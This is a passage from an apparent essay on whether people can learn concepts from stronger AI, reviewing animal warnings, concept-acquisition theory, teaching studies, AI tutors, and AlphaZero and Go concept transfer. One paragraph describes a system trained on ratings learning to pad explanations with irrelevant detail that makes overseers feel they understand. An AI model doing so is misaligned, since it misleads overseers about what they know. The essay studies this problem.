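The experiment would also be less decisive than it sounds. A rat might memorise the turns at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 without any concept of primes, so the experiment would need to test whether it turned right at 13 and 17 the first time it reached them. Many people who learned about primes at school would also fail if they had to discover the rule by trial and error.

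Rats can learn some abstract patterns. Fountain reviews evidence that they learn hierarchical structure in sequences of responses, and Murphy, Mondragon and Murphy (2008) found that rats could learn a pattern such as A-B-A and recognise it in new sounds. Penn and colleagues discount a similar result with tamarin monkeys because the animals need only notice when a sound repeats, and they would probably discount this one for the same reason. Prime numbers have no comparable pattern that a rat could hear or see.

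A lamp that lit up at every prime-numbered junction would get the rat through the maze. The rat would know where to turn as long as the lamp worked, but not why. Most successful warnings to animals have worked this way.

### Warnings without a mechanism

The northern quoll is a cat-sized Australian marsupial whose diet includes frogs. It also attacks cane toads, which people introduced to Queensland in 1935 and whose poison can kill a quoll in a single encounter. In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) tried to teach young captive quolls to leave toads alone. They gave 31 quolls each a dead toad, weighing under two grams, that contained a drug to make them feel sick. Another 31 got no training. They then fitted all 62 with radio collars and released them where toads lived.

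Within hours, the researchers saw four untrained quolls attack large toads, go into convulsions and die. Toads killed at least five of the 17 untrained males and two of the trained ones. The team confirmed no deaths from toads among females, which are more cautious with unfamiliar prey.

| Quolls | Estimated daily survival, trained | Estimated daily survival, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 94% | 84% |
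| Males | 88% | 58% |

Some quolls counted as lost in these figures had only left the area, so true survival was probably higher. At least four of the released quolls were alive four months later.

The two trained males that died had attacked large toads. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest that the drug may not have made them sick enough, or that the size, sound and movement of a large toad may have outweighed a lesson learned from a small one. If the second explanation is right, the lesson did not transfer because the small toad, chosen for safety, was too unlike the dangerous ones. A system that taught overseers with small, harmless examples would risk the same failure.

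The quolls also learned something false about the harm. They learned that toads cause nausea, but the nausea came from a drug that the researchers had added, and the real danger is poison that can stop the heart. The lesson still protected them. But the same technique has kept coyotes and wolves from eating lambs, and crows from eating the eggs of endangered birds, so those animals gave up good food for the benefit of others. Neither a quoll nor a coyote could tell from the nausea whose interests the lesson served.

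Some animals can reconsider evidence when they learn it was misleading. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked for hidden food and then learned that an earlier clue had not come from a real treat. They were more likely to change their choice than chimpanzees whose clue had not been discredited. The quolls had no chance to reconsider, because nothing in the enclosure revealed the drug.

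Conservationists also train captive-bred animals to avoid predators before release, usually by pairing the predator with something frightening. In 1999 Yolanda van Heezik and colleagues reported that houbara bustards, large ground-living birds, survived better after release if they had met a live fox in training, but that meeting a model fox did not help. In 2007 Debra Shier and Donald Owings reported that young prairie dogs were more likely to survive their first year in the wild if they had trained alongside an experienced adult. The adult probably knew no more than the young did about how a hawk or a snake kills, but it knew how to behave when one appeared.

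An animal can learn a new warning signal. In an experiment published in 2015, the biologist Robert Magrath and colleagues played an unfamiliar sound to wild fairy-wrens in Australia while a model hawk glided overhead. The birds had ignored the sound at first, but after a few days of training, many fled to cover when they heard it alone. They did not flee from an unfamiliar sound that had been played without the hawk. Dominique Potvin, Magrath and others later played a new sound together with alarm calls the birds already knew, without showing them a hawk. The fairy-wrens learned to flee from that sound too. Neither experiment measured survival.

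The later experiment resembles defining a new term with familiar ones, and it shows that listeners can learn new warnings without anyone staging a disaster. Learning this way also makes them easier to deceive. In the Kalahari, birds called fork-tailed drongos give false alarm calls and steal the food that other animals drop as they flee.

### Better pupils, and perhaps a better teacher

People are much easier to warn than quolls. One sentence can tell a person that a toad is poisonous, even if the person has never seen a toad of that size. People can also write the warning down, add what they learn later and pass it on, whereas a quoll may not pass its aversion on to other quolls.

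Overseers can also ask questions, which could save a great deal of training. *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) relational matching* describes an experiment in which food was under whichever cup had the same relative size as the cup the experimenter had used. Two chimpanzees seemed to fail. The researchers discovered only by analysing the choices that both animals had been following a different rule, which the task did not reward. An overseer with the wrong rule in mind could state it, and the system could correct the mistake.

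A stronger AI might also teach better than the experimenters did. The baboon's fifteen thousand trials reflect both its ability and a training method that rewards correct answers without explaining the wrong ones. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, notes that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead to relational thought in people, and suggests that animals might advance further if they had those experiences. An AI that understood how its overseers learn could identify the experiences they lacked and choose examples and notation to suit each of them.

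Even good teaching may fail if the learner has no related ability to build on. The macaques used tokens for "same" and "different" correctly, but the tokens did not help them compare one relation with another. Likewise, if an AI gave its overseers a word for a pattern they could not notice, they might learn to apply the word in familiar cases without understanding it. The experiments cannot show how often this would happen, because they do not establish whether the gap between people and a stronger AI would be like that between a three-year-old and an adult, or closer to that between Conitzer's ants and their human advisers.

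## Studies of how people learn from those who know more

A child who fails a matching test at two may pass it at four, so people do gain new abilities. How they gain concepts is less clear. Fodor thought that human minds are closed to some truths, and he also argued that people never learn concepts. If he was right, no lesson could teach overseers a concept they lack.

### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

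Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, transcribe a symposium at which Fodor set out the argument in three steps:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them.
2. Learners must state each hypothesis in concepts they already have. A basic concept is one that nobody can build out of others, so a learner could state the right hypothesis about it only by using the concept itself.
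3. Most everyday concepts are basic.

The first two steps imply that nobody ever learns a basic concept. All three steps together imply that people have not learned most of the concepts they use.

*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes the kind of experiment Fodor had in mind. People see shapes of various colours and sizes and work out what counts as a "dax". If a dax is anything small or red, they can discover this only if they already have the concepts "small", "red" and "or". In Fodor's view, they learn which concept the word expresses but don't gain a new concept.

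The third step relies on the fact that attempts to define ordinary words have failed. Fodor could find exact definitions only for terms designed to have them, such as "prime number". He therefore concluded that even the concept of a carburettor is innate, and that experience can only trigger it. In 1981 he admitted, "I am not convinced myself." By 2005 he thought he could do without the third step, because even a concept with a definition could not be learned. To learn that a bachelor is an unmarried man, people must be able to think about unmarried men, and Fodor held that anyone who can do so already has the concept of a bachelor.

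This is less discouraging for warnings than it sounds, because Fodor had to suppose that people are born with the makings of every concept anyone has ever used, including those of quantum mechanics. A stock that large might well include whatever overseers need to understand a warning. They would still need experiences that triggered the right concepts, and arranging those experiences would be much like teaching.

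The revised argument also requires little for someone to have a concept. Fodor rejected the idea that having one means being able to do something, such as telling bachelors from husbands. But overseers need to use a warning, with limited time and memory. Rule and Piantadosi compare the mind to a programming language. No program written in Python lets Python express something it could not express before, but they argue that people who learn new combinations of old concepts almost certainly gain expressive power in practice. For example, a doctor who takes in "the gas binds to haemoglobin" as one step has gained something of this kind.

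Other critics attack the first step. Jerry Samet pointed out that people learn to avoid a food without testing hypotheses, and the quolls that learned to avoid toads presumably did the same. At the symposium, Jean Mandler argued that babies form their first concepts by redescribing what they see, using about 16 innate ideas about space and movement. In her account, a baby thinks of an animal as something that starts moving by itself and responds to other things from a distance. But babies would still be building every concept from a fixed set of ideas. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) complain that replies to Fodor typically do not explain how anyone acquires a new basic concept.

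### How children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey has tried to explain exactly that. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, argues that people can memorise a set of related symbols before they understand them, and work out the meanings later. She calls the symbols placeholders and the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her main example is counting:

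1. Children memorise the number words in order. At first the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d".
2. They learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three" and sometimes "four". Carey thinks they can do this because even infants can keep track of a few objects at once.
3. They notice an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one object.
4. They conclude that the same holds for the rest of the list, so "seven" means one more than "six".

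According to *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (Carey and Barner, 2019), middle-class American children can usually recite the numbers up to about ten shortly after turning two. A child at the second step of learning what these words mean can hand an experimenter two toy fish when asked, but gives the wrong number when asked for five. Between three and a half and four, children become able to count out any number on their list. In Carey's account, they get the meaning of "seven" partly from its place in a list they learned by rote, rather than defining it with concepts they had as babies.

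Children might instead attach each number word to a rough sense of quantity, such as the one that lets people see which of two crowds is bigger. Carey and Barner describe experimental evidence against this. Experimenters trained 60 children who had recently learned to count until each could reliably pick the picture of "ten" animals from a pair. For some children, the other picture showed 20. Those children chose correctly only 52% of the time when they saw new animals in new arrangements, though children of that age can easily see the difference between ten and 20.

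Later research suggests that the final step is slower than Carey first proposed. Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues report in *Starting small* that most American children can count a set of objects by age three and a half, but generally don't understand until about six that adding one object always means moving up one word. For about two years, then, a child can hand over exactly seven fish without understanding the rule that makes counting work. Carey and Barner now describe the process as gradual, and say children may at first count by following a procedure they don't understand.

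Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that Carey's account presupposes what it is meant to explain. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite up to "nine" and have both concluded that the next word means one more object. Fran then learns the usual words, while Jan learns a circular list in which "none" follows "nine". Jan therefore calls ten biscuits "none" and 21 biscuits "one". Jan follows the rule about the next word as strictly as Fran does, but Jan's system has only ten numbers. Fran gets the ordinary numbers only because Fran has also learned how to continue the list for ever, and the analogy does not explain how Fran learned this.

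*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) offers a partial answer with a computer model that looks for a simple rule to fit the number words it encounters. The model could consider circular systems like Jan's, but it settled on the usual one because a circular rule is more complicated and the evidence did not require it. However, the programmers had given the model the operations it needed, including the ability to form rules that refer to themselves, so Fodor could say that it had merely found a concept it could already express.

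The philosopher Georges Rey makes a similar reply to Carey. According to Rule and Piantadosi, Rey grants that bootstrapping may increase what a mind can do in practice, but denies that it increases what the mind could express in principle. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), Carey maintains that bootstrapping creates new resources for representing the world. Overseers need only an increase in what they can do in practice, so they don't have to settle this dispute.

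Jan's case is more worrying because Jan gives the right answer for every plate of one to nine biscuits. A transfer test would reveal the misunderstanding only if it used a plate with more than nine biscuits.

### Weight, density and the sun's pull

Carey thinks bootstrapping also produces scientific concepts. Many children start with a single idea of heaviness that covers both weight and density. To them, the formula "density equals weight divided by volume" means only that one thing equals a second divided by a third.

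Carey describes a course that Carol Smith designed to help children separate weight from density. Children who insist that a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain why 50 grains weigh something. They use a sensitive balance to weigh a fingerprint. Then they study drawings of dots spread evenly among boxes, where the dots stand for weight, the boxes for volume and the number of dots per box for density. The drawings help them work out a rule for which objects will float in which liquids, which they could not state while they had only the idea of heaviness.

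Carey reports that a large proportion of secondary-school students never acquire the scientific concepts of matter and weight, although their courses are meant to teach them. Many students can therefore fail to learn a concept that humans are able to understand, even when expert teachers are available.

The astronomer Johannes Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever came from the sun and moved the planets. With no teacher, he spent years working out how it behaved by comparing it with light and magnetism. Children have an easier task because they learn their placeholder words from adults who know the meanings and can correct mistakes. Overseers learning a machine's concept would also have a teacher, the machine itself, but nobody else could tell them whether it was right.

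### Lectures and discussion in physics courses

Physicists have measured how well older students learn concepts such as force. Their best-known test, the Force Concept Inventory, has five answer choices per question, with the wrong ones drawn from interviews with students. Someone who believes that a thrown ball needs a force to keep it moving may therefore score below the 20% expected from guessing.

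Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from classes that had taken this test or its predecessor before and after a course. He compared them by their normalised gain, *g*, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

*g* = (final average − initial average) / (100 − initial average)

A class that rises from 40% to 55% gains 15 of a possible 60 points, so *g* is 0.25. Traditional courses consisted mainly of lectures, laboratory exercises with set instructions and exams on standard calculations. In interactive courses, students worked on activities and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers.

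| Teaching | Courses | Students | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 14 | 2,084 | 0.23 |
| Interactive | 48 | 4,458 | 0.48 |

On these averages, a class that started at 40% would finish at about 54% after a traditional course and 69% after an interactive one. No course of either kind reached 0.7.

Hake relied on teachers who volunteered their results, and he acknowledged that those with poor results usually don't report them. Teachers also chose their own methods, so those who chose interactive teaching may have been more enthusiastic. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) found the same advantage for interactive teaching in published results from about 600 classes and 45,000 students. Neither class size nor type of university made a detectable difference. Teachers may again have published selectively, though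 at least one reported a class that did worse after the course than before it.

The comparison would have been more convincing with random assignment, but the gap is large and appears in many settings. The gap suggests that overseers should not expect to understand a mechanism from a clear written explanation, which is closer to a lecture than to a discussion. They would probably learn more if the system had them predict the outcome of particular cases and responded to their mistakes.

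### Why experts explain badly

Experts often misjudge how much a listener can follow. For a 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while someone else tried to name it. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, the tappers chose from 25 songs, and listeners identified only three of the 120 they heard (2.5%). Another account, also called *Tappers and Listeners*, reports that the tappers had expected listeners to identify half.

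The tappers knew the song and probably heard the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocking. Tapping is an unusually poor way to convey a song, so we can learn little about ordinary explanations from the listeners' score. The tappers' prediction is more informative, because people who expect to be understood have little reason to try another way of explaining.

Even a small amount of learning can distort people's predictions of what others know. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2023) asked people to study trivia questions and estimate how many novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made their estimates less accurate. People do not seem to expect this effect. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) found that participants valued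 extra information when predicting how uninformed people would perform, even when it reduced their earnings.

For *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to estimate how long beginners would need to learn tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a seller of training courses, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds found that techniques meant to correct this bias did not help much, and that people with moderate experience might make better predictions than experts.

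Beginners may give better instructions than experts for some purposes. In *Bothered by Abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners teach novices to wire an electronic circuit. The experts used more abstract statements and fewer concrete ones. Novices taught by beginners did better on the original task, while those taught by experts did better on a different wiring task. The abstract ideas seem to have hindered novices on the original task but helped them on the new one.

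An AI could therefore give concrete instructions first and the abstract explanation later, when there is time. It could also let a weaker system, closer to the overseers' level, write the instructions, but the overseers would then face Davidson's question of how they know that the weaker system has understood the stronger one.

An AI might not share the experts' bias. Even if it does, it could test different explanations on many people and count how many could act on each, instead of predicting what they would understand.

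### Why novices misjudge their own understanding

Listeners also misjudge what they have understood. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. The ratings stayed well below their starting level after harder questions, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forward. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

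People's ratings of their own knowledge fell much less, or not at all, when they had to name capital cities, retell the plots of films or describe procedures such as baking biscuits. So people seem to judge fairly well whether they could carry out an instruction, but overestimate how well they understand a mechanism. Asking overseers to write out the mechanism before they rate their own understanding would be a simple safeguard.

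Choosing overseers for their expertise may not solve the problem. In an article also called *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Keil found that people with more education were generally accurate in judging how well they could explain things, but overestimated this ability in the subject they had studied most. People can also misjudge how much they are learning. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned physics students at Harvard to polished lectures or interactive classes on the same material. Students in the interactive classes scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less. Overseers who could choose how a system explained its warnings might therefore choose the less effective way.

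Irrelevant material can also make an explanation seem better. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The circular one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know.

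Some versions added that brain scans had linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge. This added nothing to either explanation, but people without training in neuroscience and students taking a neuroscience course found the circular explanations more satisfying with it, while experts did not.

Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues repeated the result in 2015. In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that the effect extends beyond neuroscience. People tend to prefer explanations that mention a more fundamental science, even when it is irrelevant. Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2024) and found a mild average effect. It was stronger for people's ratings of their own satisfaction and understanding than for mock jurors' verdicts. Irrelevant detail may therefore do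 more to make overseers feel that they understand a warning than to change what they decide.

A system can exploit this weakness without intending to deceive anyone. If developers train it on people's ratings of its explanations, it may learn to include whatever raises the ratings. The experts in Weisberg's study resisted the irrelevant material because they knew enough neuroscience to see that it explained nothing. When a warning uses a concept that no human has, overseers have no such experts to consult.

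### Learning from AI tutors

AI tutors let researchers compare how well people perform with a machine's help and how well they perform without it afterwards. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand secondary-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some had no AI.

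During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. In an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practiced without AI, and the hints group scored about the same as them. Overseers who solve every practice case with a system's help could likewise learn nothing they can use without it.

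Some tutors have done better. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students study one topic in an interactive class and another at home with an AI tutor. On tests taken immediately afterwards, the students had learned more than twice as much from the tutor, even though interactive classes had done well in Hake's survey. The staff had given the tutor worked solutions, and the tests did not measure how much the students would remember later.

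A trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), came closer to a transfer test. In the trial, 165 pupils at five British secondary schools got help with mathematics either from human tutors or from an AI whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. The pupils then tried new problems on the next topic. Pupils helped by the AI solved 66% of them, compared with 61% for pupils helped by human tutors. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the AI's messages with little or no editing. The difference is small and the trial was exploratory, but it suggests that an AI can teach at least as well as a person when someone can catch its errors.

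Two other trials used AI assistants that were not designed as tutors. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), André Barcaui gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had studied with ChatGPT scored about 58%, compared with about 69% for those who had studied without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas generally did better than those who had it write their code.

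The helpful tutors seem to have made learners do more of the thinking themselves, which fits the results from physics classes. But these trials taught mathematics, physics and programming that people already understood, so people could write the worked solutions, correct the tutor's messages and mark the tests. In the studies of counting, circuits and mobile phones, too, some human had the concept before the learner did. To find out whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has, researchers need a subject in which machines have overtaken every human teacher. Some have turned to chess, where a program has taught grandmasters.

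## Experiments in teaching people what stronger machines know

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They described the work first in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and then in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

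### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For every position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that another player could use, and they assume that it corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. This direction is a list of weights, one for each number, and most of the weights are zero.

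To find a direction, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that it had considered. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score. They looked for the simplest weights that scored the chosen continuation at least as high as the rejected one at every step *t*:

minimise ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> such that v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every t

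Here v is the list of weights, ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of their sizes, and z<sup>+</sup> and z<sup>−</sup> are the network's numbers in the chosen and rejected continuations. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 5, 2 and 7 in the chosen continuation and 5, 6 and 3 in the rejected one. Putting all the weight on the third number would work, since 7 is more than 3. (Weights of zero would also satisfy the condition as written, so a useful search has to insist on some gap between the scores.)

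Schut and colleagues took the positions from AlphaZero's own games, picking those where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were so close in strength that the better one would score only about 61% against the other, so any difference between them was something AlphaZero had learned late.

Most of the directions the researchers found were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether an AI could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the directions. The second filter kept a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games did. This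 removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original directions.

The second filter measures a concept's novelty against human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Grandmasters may know ideas that rarely come up in their games, so a concept could pass the filter without being new to them.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils in the human experiment were four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages:

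1. They solved four puzzles for each concept.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated. In the first and third stages, a solution was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The second stage was not scored, because the grandmasters were looking at the answers.

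| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

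A more serious worry is that the grandmasters learned something general. After seeing a dozen strange answers, a player may start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for them. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, which could have settled the question. The experiment with AI pupils did include this comparison. Pupils that trained on a concept learned it faster than those that trained on random positions, but they also got better at random positions, so their improvement was partly general.

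The grandmasters also had a fixed amount of study time, and they could not try their own moves to see how AlphaZero would reply. Physics students learn more when they get that kind of feedback, so the scores may understate what the grandmasters could have learned.

The first filter matters most for warnings. It kept only concepts that an AI could learn from a small set of examples, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Many of the rejected candidates were probably not concepts at all, since some fitted only a single position, but others may have been real concepts that were too hard to teach. A system that detects a danger has to explain that danger, even if it is harder to teach than the concepts a researcher could choose.

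### What the grandmasters may have learned

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange, and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

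Every strong player knows about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's plan included advancing a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that people, unlike AlphaZero, learn which ideas belong in which positions and so never examine such plans.

They describe this concept loosely as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, and admit that the two puzzles have no obvious common feature. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. That is slight evidence that people can begin to use a machine's idea before anybody can state it. Overseers might similarly learn to recognise dangerous cases from examples, but they would find it hard to teach their successors or to say where the idea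 stops applying.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger sample, because thousands of players have studied with superhuman programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing itself, reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

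Ideas from Go programs have entered human play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on why AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake. Players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Silver also recalls that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the patterns people had developed for the corners of the board, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study these new patterns.

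A free program of this kind appeared in early 2017. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of human moves had been fairly stable until then, but rose by two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving most. Shin and colleagues compared players in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, with players who had it. The soldiers did not improve significantly. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

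The players may have understood the new moves or only copied them. A further study by Shin and colleagues, published in 2023, found that players had become more inventive, especially in the opening, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. But a move that is new to human play may come straight from a program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people have chosen the same moves as such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that they are copying.

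Copying has limited value because opponents soon leave the memorised lines, but a player who memorises 30 excellent opening moves and then plays as before will still make better moves on average. To distinguish understanding from copying, researchers would need to look at what players do just after an opponent makes a move that the program did not recommend. A player who understood the opening should know how to exploit the mistake, while one who had only memorised it would have no prepared reply.

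### A strategy that people passed on

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this kind of learning with a control group and new problems. They paid 1,155 people to make ten moves through a small network, in which each link won or lost points. Players saw only the links leading from their current position. Those who avoided losses could collect up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in all, while those who accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and finish with as many as 2,650. A learning algorithm found the second strategy after about five minutes of training, but none of the 195 people in the first generation did.

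Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the players in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight. In half the groups, the algorithm took three of the eight places in the first generation. Later players saw the scores of some players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. They watched and copied that player's solutions to four networks and then worked on four new networks alone.

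In the groups without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy and four others learned it. In all 15 groups with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. Nine of these groups still had it in the last generation, three generations after people last watched a machine play. Players in the machine groups averaged about 400 points more than players in the other groups in the first generation of learners and about 230 more in the last.

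Because every network was new, players could not succeed by repeating the moves they had watched. Brinkmann and colleagues also asked them to describe their strategy in writing, but did not pass these descriptions on. In the machine groups, between 30% and 50% of each later generation mentioned deliberately accepting losses, while almost nobody in the other groups did. Many players could therefore both use the idea and explain it.

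But "accept small losses to reach a bigger prize" uses only familiar concepts. People missed it because they dislike losses and had only a few minutes to explore. Brinkmann and colleagues had also looked for a strategy of suitable difficulty. In pilot tests, people discovered simpler strategies without help and could not learn ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves. As in the chess study, the researchers had reason to think people could learn the lesson.

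The players could also see the scores, which gave them an obvious reason to follow the machines. In the first generation that could choose, 90% picked a machine. Overseers who receive a first warning about a rare catastrophe have no such scores.

### Definitions that people can use but not discover

A machine can also put what it has learned into words. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) used a program that learns relations from examples and writes them as logical rules. A simple rule would be that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of one of Y's parents. Participants could not work out the relation tested in the experiment from examples alone, but they could apply the program's definition correctly.

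Some ideas are therefore hard to discover but easy to use once stated. In a warning, a one-sentence definition might replace a long series of examples. The experiment's definition worked because it used relations people already understood. In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that rules were harder to understand when they contained terms with meaningless names, even though the logic was the same. A system that invents a term for its own convenience may make a warning harder to follow.

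Some machine concepts may have no short definition in familiar terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play. This result fits the idea that the network relies on something else, though the human concepts might still be there in a form that the method could not detect.

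### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes that people and machines should develop new words together, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin". These words would name human concepts that machines lack and machine concepts that people lack. Each word should be precise enough to be informative, general enough to be worth reusing, and stand for something that people could learn with help.

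They argue, in part, that familiar words mislead. Researchers found a unit in a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the machine's concept of sentiment matches theirs. If a warning says that a tank is "unstable", overseers may likewise assume that the system means what an engineer would.

In response to the objection that existing words are enough, Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe anything new by combining them, but argue that the description could be too long for anyone to think with. Someone who had to spell out what a house is every time would never arrive at "houseboat". A short name addresses only the length, so it will not help people who cannot follow the long description either. Others expect the gap to close by itself as models improve, but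 Hewitt and colleagues think it will widen once machines can do things that nobody knows how to do.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to teach a language model a new word. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers. The researchers add a word with its own list and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They put the word into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with the kind of answer they want. They then adjust the new word's numbers until the model tends to produce such answers. For one word, the example answers were single sentences. When a request included that word, a model called Gemma, which normally wrote about 43 sentences, answered almost as briefly as the examples.

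The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of this word. One of its suggestions was "lack", which made no sense to them. But when they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell to about 16 sentences. With the same phrase, the median length of answers from Gemini, a larger model that had never been trained on the word, fell from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

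Researchers tested a model's account of a word by putting the account in the word's place and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. Over seven concepts, the trained words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the examples. The model's longer descriptions closed 83%, and its first-choice synonyms only 25%. One word made the model use "like" much more often, but the model's description of that word had only about a third of the effect. Overseers could use the same test to catch a bad definition without understanding the concept.

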